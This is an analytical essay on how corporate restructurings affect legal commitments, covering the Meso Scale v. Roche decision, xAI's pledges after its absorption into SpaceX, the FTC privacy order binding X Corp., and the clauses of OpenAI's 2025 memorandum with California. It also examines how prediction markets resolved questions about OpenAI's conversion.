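Many contracts prohibit each party from assigning the agreement (transferring its rights or duties to somebody else) without the other's consent. *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, shows that such a clause may not stop a party from being acquired by a new owner.

In 2007 the Swiss company Roche bought BioVeris, a maker of diagnostic technology, through a reverse triangular merger. BioVeris had an agreement with another diagnostics company, Meso Scale, that prohibited assignment "by operation of law or otherwise" without consent. Roche had not asked for consent, and Meso Scale sued, arguing that the merger amounted to an assignment, particularly since Roche had turned BioVeris into a shell that did little more than hold intellectual property.

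The court ruled for Roche because BioVeris owned its contract rights before and after the merger, so they had not passed to anyone else. It reasoned that a reverse triangular merger resembles a purchase of shares, which Delaware law does not treat as an assignment by the company whose shares are bought. If Meso Scale had wanted a veto over a new owner, it could have negotiated a change-of-control clause. The court declined to follow *SQL Solutions v. Oracle*, a 1991 federal decision in California that had treated this kind of merger as a transfer of a software license. A court might therefore rule differently on a contract under another state's law, or on a license of patents or copyrights.

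The reasoning in *Meso Scale* fits xAI's second step but not its third. X.AI Holdings Corp. did not survive the third step, so its contracts passed to another legal entity by operation of law, and a clause like the one in *Meso Scale* might have required consent. The operating companies below it stayed in place and only their ownership changed, so their contracts do not raise this problem.

Under the decision, the target remains bound by the contract after the sale and can't argue that it lapsed when the owner changed. But the other party has no say over who the new owner is, and the new owner can hollow out the target without breaching a ban on assignment. The court saw the argument about hollowing but was not persuaded. A lab that promised a government "not to assign this agreement" could still be sold to a buyer with no interest in safety testing.

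### What a real dissolution would change

Musk said xAI would be "dissolved", which could mean at least three legal operations, with quite different results for anyone to whom xAI has made a promise. The table is based on the assumption that X.AI Holdings LLC has debts, contracts and pledges of its own.

| Operation | Debts and legal claims | Contracts | Voluntary pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream merger: the LLC merges into SpaceX | SpaceX owes them, and creditors can reach all its assets | They pass to SpaceX, unless a clause prevents transfer by operation of law | SpaceX may adopt or ignore them |
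| Dissolution: the LLC settles its debts and distributes what is left to SpaceX | Creditors can usually pursue SpaceX for a limited time, up to the value it received | They end or go into default, unless SpaceX takes them over | The company that made them is gone |
| Transfer of assets: staff and models move to another SpaceX company | They stay with the LLC, unless the other company assumes them or an exception applies | They stay with the LLC, unless the parties assign them | They stay with a company that has no models |

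The upstream merger is the best of these options for creditors and the worst for SpaceX, which would lose the protection it obtained in February. A transfer of assets would give claimants a better case than anyone had against Microsoft, even though it would look safer for SpaceX. SpaceX would own both the seller and the buyer, the staff and operations would carry over, and the seller might then close. Those are the main signs of a de facto merger and of a mere continuation.

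All three operations could also leave the operating companies intact. If SpaceX removed only the intermediate holding company, the company that employs the engineers would have a new direct parent but keep its obligations. A reader told that "xAI has been dissolved" would therefore need to ask which company was dissolved.

### Who is bound by xAI's promises

Whether the Seoul pledge of May 2024 still binds anyone depends on which company made it. If TaxProf Blog's reconstruction is right, X.AI Holdings Corp. was not yet the parent company, and the signatory was most likely the company that ran the AI business at the time. That company is now an operating company two levels below SpaceX. The group has been taken over twice, but the company did not disappear in either merger, so the pledge still has a promisor, although nobody can sue to enforce it.

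xAI published its Risk Management Framework, which sets out how it will test models for severe risks and limit them, in 2025. A policy of this kind binds a company only as far as the company chooses, and whoever runs the business can rewrite it. Since January 2026, however, a California law has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. MLex notes that SpaceX named this law among xAI's regulatory risks, along with New York's equivalent and the European Union's AI Act. The state can therefore hold the developer to its current framework whatever the developer is called. The duty comes from a statute that doesn't mention xAI.

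xAI's testing agreement with the US government is newer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated May 5, 2026, announces agreements with "Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI". CAISI is a center within the Commerce Department that had changed its own name the year before. Under the agreements, it evaluates models before their release, often in versions with reduced safeguards, and continues to assess them afterwards. SpaceX had owned xAI for three months by then, but the announcement does not mention SpaceX. Microsoft is a parent corporation, while Google DeepMind is a unit of Google and xAI is a subsidiary of SpaceX.

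The announcement does not specify which legal entity "xAI" refers to or what happens if the business moves. If an xAI company signed, that company remains a party under its new brand, but SpaceX does not become a party merely by owning it. If SpaceX moved Grok's development into the parent company, CAISI's agreement would cover only a subsidiary with nothing to test, unless it extends to affiliates or successors. The government could then ask SpaceX to sign a new agreement, and SpaceX would have reason to agree because it has large government contracts.

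SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. This leaves the opposite gap, because the parent has made the commitments but the models may belong to a subsidiary that hasn't.

That is less of a problem than it sounds, because a parent company can direct its subsidiaries. Whether SpaceX has promised to do so depends on what "SpaceX" means in the Accord. SpaceX's prospectus defined the name as Space Exploration Technologies Corp. "and its consolidated subsidiaries", which would include the AI business. If the Accord covers only the parent, SpaceX could keep its promises without changing anything at the subsidiary that develops Grok. Few officials would accept that, but because the commitments are voluntary, they could do little except complain.

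The parent's name may not last either. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that SpaceX's board has formed a committee to evaluate a combination with Tesla, Musk's car company, and that Tesla has formed its own. If SpaceX merged into Tesla, the Accord would name a company that no longer existed. A merger in the other direction would keep the name, but it would then also cover a car business.

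### The privacy order that followed Twitter

One obligation has passed down this chain of companies with very little doubt about whom it binds. In 2011 the FTC ordered Twitter to protect its users' data after hackers broke into its systems. The agency later found that Twitter had targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied to secure their accounts. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accepted a stricter order. It must run a privacy and security program, have outsiders assess the program every two years, and answer the FTC's written demands within 14 days. The duties last until 2042, according to the privacy group EPIC.

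The order, which is attached to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), defines the respondent as "Twitter, Inc. ('Twitter'), and its successors and assigns". For the provisions on the privacy program and the outside assessments, the definition also includes "any business that Respondent controls directly or indirectly", except those that do not serve US residents and those that do not handle US residents' data for the social network.

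Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, five months after the order. On March 15, 2023, Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp. and ceased to exist. X Corp. then passed to xAI in 2025 and to SpaceX in 2026. Under merger law, X Corp. would probably have inherited the order even without the successor language, but that language removes any doubt. It also adds protection in asset sales, where merger law gives none. If SpaceX sold the social network's assets to another company, the FTC could argue that the buyer was an "assign", and the Supreme Court's decision in *Golden State Bottling* suggests that a buyer who knows of an agency's order can be bound by it.

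The definition covers a company that X Corp. buys, but not a company that buys X Corp., which is neither its successor nor a business it controls. SpaceX, X.AI Holdings LLC and the AI operating company, which is X Corp.'s sister company, are therefore probably not respondents. The order partly makes up for this by regulating what happens to the data. X Corp. must assess the privacy risks before it introduces any new practice that gives access to users' information. It would have to carry out that assessment before giving the engineers who train Grok a new kind of access to private user data, even though the order doesn't name the engineers' employer.

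X Corp. has tried twice to get out of the order. In July 2023 it asked a federal court for relief, and the court refused that November. On May 15, 2026, it petitioned the FTC, which can reopen an order if facts or law have changed enough or if the public interest requires it. X Corp. first argues that the FTC imposed the order on "a company that no longer exists". Musk replaced the owners, the board and the senior executives, and the people responsible for the misuse of phone numbers have left. X Corp. cites a 1995 case in which the FTC set aside orders against National Comics Publications and a sister company after National Comics had become DC Comics under new owners.

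X Corp. does not deny that the order applies to it. In its petition, the company cites its compliance, reporting that it has answered more than 200 demand letters and that an outside assessor found no material violations. It argues that the FTC should release it because it is so unlike Twitter. That argument is weaker because the order's drafters provided for successors, so the change of company can hardly count as unforeseen. The departure of the responsible staff and the clean assessments are better grounds, since they bear on whether users still need the protection.

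In the petition, X Corp. also objects to the cost of the order, which it puts at close to $17 million since 2022, and accuses the FTC under President Biden of using the order to demand information about journalists. It relies on a finding by California courts that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the advertising use, although the state's supreme court has agreed to review that case on the question of who may sue. Its last argument, about AI, invokes its corporate affiliates. X Corp. describes itself as the center of "a family of companies—including xAI" and complains that the order diverts engineers from innovation.

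The FTC (2026) invited public comment on X Corp.'s petition in June. Twelve states led by Iowa supported the company, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). EPIC and other privacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the petition. Budington (2026) wrote in the Foundation's *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a company should not escape privacy compliance "because it changed its name". Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that the order was already in place when Musk bought the company, and that the FTC's two Republican commissioners at the time had called the order an "excellent settlement".

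The FTC has not announced a decision, so the order appears to remain in force. Because of the order's successor clause, X Corp. has to request release publicly and give reasons, but the clause cannot make the FTC refuse. X Corp. has also asked the FTC to end the order by the close of 2026, about 16 years early, if it is unwilling to set the order aside immediately.

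## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general was meant to govern a change of corporate form, but unlike the FTC's order against Twitter, it has no successor clause.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for research. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, capped investors' earnings and was entitled to any profit above the cap. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing the subsidiary with a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business on its own, while the nonprofit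 would pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could block OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity", and California's supervises charities that hold assets there. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organizers include a former OpenAI employee, urged both to object. The campaign's *An Open Letter* (April 2025) argued that the nonprofit's control was so important to its charitable purpose that giving it up would violate the duty owed to the public. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and the restructuring closed on October 28. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

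| Feature | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's control | It managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | It appoints the PBC's directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
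| The nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers in the first row |

### Owning shares and appointing directors

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation owned 26% of the PBC, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. A 26% stake would not normally give the Foundation control, but it also holds a separate class of shares, Class N, with the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Its control therefore depends on keeping the Class N shares, whether or not it keeps its 26% stake.

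Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders, as well as the Foundation, remove directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, removing directors against the Foundation's wishes when the restructuring closed would have taken about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would then have appointed the replacements. Issuing more shares to other investors makes removal easier because it reduces the Foundation's percentage stake.

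### Who made the promises to California

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement between the attorney general, acting for the people of California, and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. The text uses "OpenAI" to mean the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, but the PBC is not itself a party. Many of the 28 numbered paragraphs nevertheless set out what "the PBC" will do, so they are promises by the nonprofit about its subsidiary. These promises work as long as the nonprofit can direct the PBC, and it depends on Class N shares to do so.

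The lack of a successor clause hardly matters on the state's side. Attorney General Rob Bonta made the agreement on behalf of the people of California, and the text refers to the attorney general's decisions in "his/her sole discretion", which indicates that the drafters had later office-holders in mind. The gap is more serious on OpenAI's side. Paragraph 23 confines the terms to the parties "expressly made the subject of this MOU", and paragraph 25 excludes any understanding outside the text. If the nonprofit merged into another organization, that organization would probably inherit its duties under merger law. But a company that bought the PBC's models could cite both paragraphs to show that it had made no commitments to California.

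OpenAI cannot end the memorandum on its own, because paragraph 27 allows termination only if both parties agree in writing. The memorandum has no expiry date, whereas X Corp.'s order expires in 2042. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, while the Seoul pledge has no adjudicator.

### How the clauses refer to things

Paragraph 2 provides that the nonprofit will keep control of the PBC "so long as" it holds Class N stock, and lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up that stock. Paragraph 7 has the same condition. While the nonprofit holds the stock, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission in its charter, sell material assets or, with an exception for acquisitions, create new shares with voting rights in director elections.

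The nonprofit must also approve any change to the PBC's charter or bylaws that would disproportionately harm the Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise". Without those words, the PBC might merge into an empty subsidiary with a different charter and argue that it had not amended its own. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred shareholders a vote on a merger of that kind because their rights covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

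Paragraph 3 gives the PBC the same mission as the nonprofit and ties the nonprofit's mission to the text "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation". If the memorandum had referred to "OpenAI's mission statement", readers could now dispute which one it meant, because nonprofits also describe their mission in annual tax filings, and OpenAI's description there has changed. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely". Willison (2026) compared the texts in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and showed that the 2024 version replaced several sentences with a single one about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Paragraph 3 is less clear about duration. It provides only that the mission will remain the same "as of the Recapitalization", which could mean only on the closing date.

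The most detailed provisions concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. Under paragraph 8, the PBC's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This includes all decisions by members of the committee "or any successor committee thereto". Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

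Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and gives it the powers in a written consent that the board adopted on September 15, 2024. Because the paragraph refers to a fixed document, a later board resolution cannot quietly narrow what OpenAI promised. However, OpenAI had not published the consent when Not For Private Gain called for its release in November 2025, and the memorandum quotes only part of it. Paragraph 9 also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the committee an "effective approval right" consistent with "current practice" before the restructuring. The paragraph doesn't describe that practice, so a later attorney general would have to reconstruct it from OpenAI's records.

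Paragraph 10 names Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair only as of the restructuring's closing. Every chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the PBC's board, but the chair may attend all of that board's meetings. The drafters could therefore choose Kolter without making the clause depend on him staying. Kolter still led the committee in September 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

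Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the mission in the PBC's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares
- moving either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a transaction but cannot veto it. To stop it, the office would have to go to court under charity law or the memorandum. Paragraph 20 makes the notice more useful, because a notice that omits material facts does not count as filed and the nonprofit must reimburse the attorney general for outside experts.

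### Delaware's version

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection after securing commitments from OpenAI, but did not sign a memorandum with the company. Her office hired its own lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis for the review. Most of the conditions closely match California's. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's paragraph on the safety committee, which uses the same words as California's about a successor committee.

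The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is clearer than California's text in a few places. It describes the nonprofit's mission as remaining in place "after the recapitalization", which removes the doubt about the closing date. It also refers directly to the PBC using the Charter's principles, while California requires the PBC to "publish" the Charter, which describes the principles the PBC will use.

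The two states' terms on directors differ slightly, and the difference may already matter. Both states wanted a second member of the nonprofit's board, besides the committee's chair, to stay off the PBC's board within a year. Delaware's summary requires the nonprofit's board to have at least two such directors, while California requires that "at least one current NFP director" serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, a researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). If Christiano sits only on that board, the appointment meets Delaware's condition. Whether it meets California's depends on whether "current" means a director in October 2025 or a director when the year is up. If it means a director in October 2025, one of the original directors also had to leave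 the PBC's board by October 28, 2026. The wording has therefore made compliance arguable within a year, although the attorney general is unlikely to sue, since a new director with expertise in safety serves the purpose of the clause at least as well.

### Five events that would test the text

Renaming the committee would change nothing, because a court would treat it as the same body. Replacing it would be more difficult to resolve. Suppose the nonprofit abolished the committee and the PBC set up a "risk committee" to do its work. The rule in paragraph 8 would apply to the new body if it counted as a successor. Paragraphs 9 to 11, which cover the committee's place in the nonprofit, its chair and its power to halt a release, do not mention successors. OpenAI could argue that the drafters mentioned successors only where they meant to include them. The attorney general would have the stronger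 argument, because paragraph 9 requires the committee to remain in the nonprofit, so abolishing it would already be a breach. Repeating the five words about successors in those paragraphs, or including them in the definition of the committee, would have avoided the dispute.

If the PBC merged into another firm, it would cease to exist, and so would its charter, including the rule that only the mission counts on safety questions. Its contracts with the nonprofit would pass to the surviving company under Delaware's merger statute. Almost all of the memorandum's protections apply before the deal. Under paragraph 7, the nonprofit could refuse to approve any "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in investors' agreements usually includes mergers in which the existing shareholders lose control. The nonprofit would also have to notify the attorney general before consenting to a change of control.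 Once it had consented, no clause would expressly require the merged company to copy the old charter or make the same promises to California.

The most damaging change would be for the nonprofit to give up its Class N stock, because the control in paragraph 2 and the approvals in paragraph 7 would both lapse. This would happen even if the stock went to another charity with the same mission, because the text requires "the NFP" to hold it. The committee might also lose its authority, since the passage that paragraph 9 quotes from the 2024 consent covers the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates", and the PBC would no longer be one. The attorney general would presumably get 21 days' notice, although the memorandum doesn't define "change of control". After that, the main safeguard would be the directors' legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, which existed before the memorandum and is restated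 in paragraph 5.

California and Delaware both identify the Charter by its page on OpenAI's website, without a date, so it is unclear which text applies if OpenAI rewrites that page. California's phrase "as published at" that address could mean the text of October 27, 2025, or whatever the page currently contains. The drafters fixed other documents explicitly, with "currently" in paragraph 3 and a date in paragraph 9, so OpenAI could argue that they left the Charter open on purpose. The attorney general could answer that a promise to publish principles is worthless if OpenAI can replace them at will. Paragraph 19 does not require OpenAI to give notice of changes to the Charter. The old wording would be easy to prove, because the ETO AGORA archive has a copy. Attaching the Charter to the memorandum would have made clear which text applies and added only about a page.

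If OpenAI wanted to sell its leading models, the nonprofit would have to approve, because its approval is required for any sale of assets that are material to the PBC and its subsidiaries as a whole, and the models surely are. But paragraph 19 doesn't list asset sales, so the attorney general might get advance notice only if the sale also amounted to a change of control or charity law separately required notice. After the sale, the committee would have no power to halt the models unless the buyer agreed to it or an exception in successor law applied. These safeguards would be even less likely to cover a license, because it may not count as a "sale". Microsoft obtained what it needed from Inflection through a license and a round of hiring. A similar deal could leave OpenAI with its committee, its Class N structure and its promises to California, but few of the people who build the models.

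### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Jennings presented the outcome as requiring "primacy for safety and security" and warned in the press that her office was willing to go to court. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Their case depends on powers that critics of an ordinary PBC would lack. They can act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty to the mission, for example by approving a dangerous release for commercial reasons, and they can enforce the specific conditions. The PBC's senior staff must be available to meet with California's office every quarter.

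Not For Private Gain considered the restructuring "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but called it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal. Its main concern was that the Foundation and the PBC have nearly the same directors. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board, where they must balance the mission against shareholders' interests on most subjects. If those directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, their power to appoint each other would do little for the public and would mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

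The campaign also doubted that part-time directors could supervise a company with thousands of employees unless the safety committee had its own staff. It noted that the Foundation holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favor speed when deciding whether to hold a model back.

Harsher critics regard the nonprofit's control as a formality. The *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. That month the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had an undisputed legal right to fire Altman but could not make the decision last, so on this view, writing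 more rights into a memorandum would not give the nonprofit control in practice.

The events of 2023 are strong evidence that staff and investors can defeat a decision to replace the chief executive. They are weaker evidence about a decision to delay one model, because a delay threatens fewer jobs and investments and the committee can order it without removing anyone. Who sits on the committee matters more than the wording here, and Christiano's appointment is a reason for some optimism. However, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The memorandum gives outsiders little to verify. The PBC must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, but the committee does not have to publish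 its decisions, and the meetings with the attorney general are private.

### Two promises that depended on AGI

In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions the state had obtained.

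Only OpenAI is responsible for deciding whether the trigger has occurred. That was a remote concern in 2018, but Christiano noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. A rival with similar prospects could plausibly meet the two-year condition. OpenAI could still argue that the rival was not value-aligned, that it was not ahead, or that automating research falls short of the Charter's definition of AGI. Not For Private Gain also said that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

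In June 2026, the Charter's page still carried the promise to step aside for another project. By then OpenAI had published a second set of principles elsewhere on its site, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found no mention of stepping aside in the new one. In the closest passage, Altman anticipates periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. In its policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones.

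California's drafters did not specify what would happen if OpenAI rewrote the Charter. OpenAI left the Charter unchanged but began working from another document. It can fairly argue that the two sets of principles are compatible and that the PBC uses both. But if the new principles guide decisions in place of the Charter, OpenAI has made the Charter ineffective without changing its text, and a clause fixing that text would not have prevented this. Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. This is a promise to explain changes, much like the one in the Seoul pledge.

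The other promise tied to AGI was in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. When the companies renegotiated in October 2025, they extended Microsoft's license to models built after AGI and agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

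The AGI clause was much better drafted than the Charter, because neither side controlled the adjudicator and Microsoft's research rights would end on a set date whatever the adjudicator decided. The clause lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's license, now non-exclusive, would run through 2032, and that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone.

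The new terms rely on dates that both companies can easily verify, so they are much less likely to lead to a lawsuit, but they no longer depend on what OpenAI builds. That may suit both companies, but Not For Private Gain had valued the original exclusion because it left open the possibility that OpenAI would not commercialize AGI if holding it back was better for humanity. Microsoft and OpenAI could remove that safeguard by themselves because the public was not a party to their contract. OpenAI's memorandum with California is harder to undo, since OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's agreement.

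### Musk's lawsuit and a possible stock listing

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the claim at $150 billion. Had Musk won, a court might have reversed the restructuring the memorandum is based on, and the memorandum has no clause for that. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Because the case was decided on timing, the verdict doesn't establish that the conversion was consistent with the nonprofit's purpose.

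The next change of form may be a stock listing. OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but said it had not decided on timing and "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A listing alone would not trigger the notice in paragraph 19, provided the nonprofit kept its Class N shares with their rights intact. But selling new shares to the public would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake, making it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors. Investors might also press the nonprofit to give up its Class N shares, a decision that paragraph 2 leaves to the nonprofit's board.

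A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue. While OpenAI is unlisted, Delaware law requires shareholders suing over the balancing duty to hold at least 2% of the stock, or about $17 billion at the company's June 2026 valuation of $852 billion. After a listing, an investor with $2 million of stock could sue the directors for giving the mission too much weight or too little. Members of the public, whom the mission is meant to benefit, would still have to rely on the attorneys general.

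## Forecasting questions about OpenAI's restructuring

Forecasters on several websites tried to predict whether OpenAI would become a for-profit company or leave its nonprofit's control. The questions defined the event differently, and even after the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, one had a forecast probability of almost 100% while two others were below 10%.

On Polymarket, traders use real money to buy contracts that pay $1 if the answer is Yes, so a price of 26 cents implies a 26% chance. Manifold is similar but uses a play currency called mana. On Metaculus, forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site publishes the median, weighted toward recent forecasts. It scores each forecaster once the answer is known.

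### One event under different tests

Polymarket had the broadest rules. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, any official move from OpenAI's capped-profit structure to a for-profit model in 2025 would count. Manifold's *OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?* added a condition about control, and Metaculus' *Before 2026, will OpenAI's commercial operations cease to be governed by its…* (2024) was only about the nonprofit's board. The table also includes an early Polymarket question, Accrue's *Will OpenAI be for-profit by March?*, and a loosely worded Manifold question, *Will the for-profit arm of OpenAI be shut down or otherwise separated*.

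| Question and deadline | What counts as Yes | Participation | Price and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, March 31, 2024 | OpenAI itself announces that it has become a for-profit entity | $7,000 traded | OpenAI made no such announcement |
| Polymarket, March 31, 2025 | OpenAI becomes a PBC or another kind of for-profit, removes its profit caps, or leaves the nonprofit's control | 2,129 traders, $246,000 | Last trades at about 99.9 cents for No |
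| Polymarket, December 31, 2025 | The same | 529 traders, $388,000 | Last trades at 99.9 cents for Yes |
| Manifold, end of 2024 | The core business is a for-profit corporation and "is no longer controlled by a non-profit board" | 76 traders | Resolved No |
| Manifold, end of 2025 | The same | 77 traders, later 119 | 38%, then 4%, 9% and 7%; no resolution posted by then |
| Metaculus, end of 2025 | Commercial operations "cease to be governed" by the nonprofit's board | 33 forecasters, later 70 | 90%, then 2.5%; no resolution posted by then |
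| Manifold, end of 2025 | The for-profit arm is shut down or "otherwise separated" from the nonprofit | 30 traders | 11% after the restructuring |

OpenAI's business had been a for-profit company since 2019, so "becoming a for-profit" had no obvious meaning. Polymarket's 2025 rules defined it to include becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). Once OpenAI's business became a PBC, the answer was Yes whether or not the nonprofit kept control, so the market price did not measure the chance that it would.

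Polymarket's 2024 rules would have given the opposite answer for the same event. They counted only an announcement by OpenAI that it had turned from a nonprofit into a for-profit entity. OpenAI wrote in *Built to benefit everyone*, its statement on the restructuring, that it "remains a nonprofit". Semafor's *OpenAI completes restructure as for-profit company* (2025) called the same event a "conversion into a for-profit company". The answer to a question can therefore depend on whether it relies on OpenAI's description or the press's.

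The Metaculus forecast fell from 90% in late 2024 to 2.5%, mainly because in May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control (O'Brien and Beaty, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, 2025). The forecasters at 90% had misjudged what OpenAI would do, which is the kind of error a forecasting question is meant to reveal.

The wording was also somewhat ambiguous. The nonprofit's board used to run the business directly, whereas the PBC has its own board, appointed by the nonprofit. A strict reader could say the nonprofit's board still controls the business but no longer governs it. The forecast remained at 2.5% after the restructuring closed, so few forecasters expected Metaculus to rule that way.

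On Manifold, the price moved because traders changed their minds about the rules. On October 28, when the price was 38%, the question's author wrote that the condition about control would be met if the nonprofit had only indirect control through its shares and did not "constitutionally have ultimate authority". One trader had already quoted Delaware's announcement that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. After others agreed that this made the answer a "very clear no", the price fell to 4%.

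The next day the author wrote that the condition had not been met, but left the question open because the year wasn't over. The words "read description" were added to the title, and the price rose slightly, to 9% on Manifold and 7% in Manifold's later copy of the question. The author's second statement suggests the final answer will be No, which was also the answer to Manifold's 2024 question with the same wording.

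The author's two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since the first was conditional, but its condition doesn't fit the facts. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares whose rights are set out in the PBC's charter, so it is both control through shares and constitutional authority. The answer would have been No on the first day if the author had defined control as the power to appoint most of the directors, but Yes if the author had defined it as owning most of the stock, because the nonprofit has 26%.

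### How a loose rule distorts a price

A trader who expects a dispute over the wording has to predict the ruling as well as the event. Suppose a question is meant to find out whether a nonprofit will lose control of its company, and there is a 40% chance that the company restructures. If it does, there is a 50% chance that whoever decides the question will rule Yes regardless of who controls the company. The nonprofit has a 10% chance of losing control whether or not the company restructures.

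Call these three probabilities r, a and s. The price should be:

r × a + (1 − r) × s = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

A reader who sees a price of 26% will think the nonprofit is more than twice as likely to lose control as it really is. The error is r × (a − s), or 16 percentage points. It would be negative if the person resolving the question were unlikely to say Yes even when the nonprofit had lost control.

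In principle, a reader could remove the error by estimating r and a and solving for s. But the result depends heavily on a, which is a guess about somebody else's judgment. With a price of 26% and a 40% chance of restructuring, s is about 17% if the reader puts a at 40%, but about 3% if the reader puts it at 60%.

The price can also move when the nonprofit's chance of losing control hasn't changed. In this example that chance is 10% throughout, but the price jumps from 26% to 50% when the restructuring closes, or falls to 10% if the company drops the plan. It would be a mistake to treat the jump as a warning about the nonprofit.

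Once a restructuring has closed and its terms are public, the price mostly reflects traders' predictions of how the question will be ruled on. The price on Manifold fell from 38% to 4% in about a day, although OpenAI's structure did not change during that time. This was a small play-money market, and some traders may not have read the terms at first, but the fall suggests how much opinions about a ruling can change.

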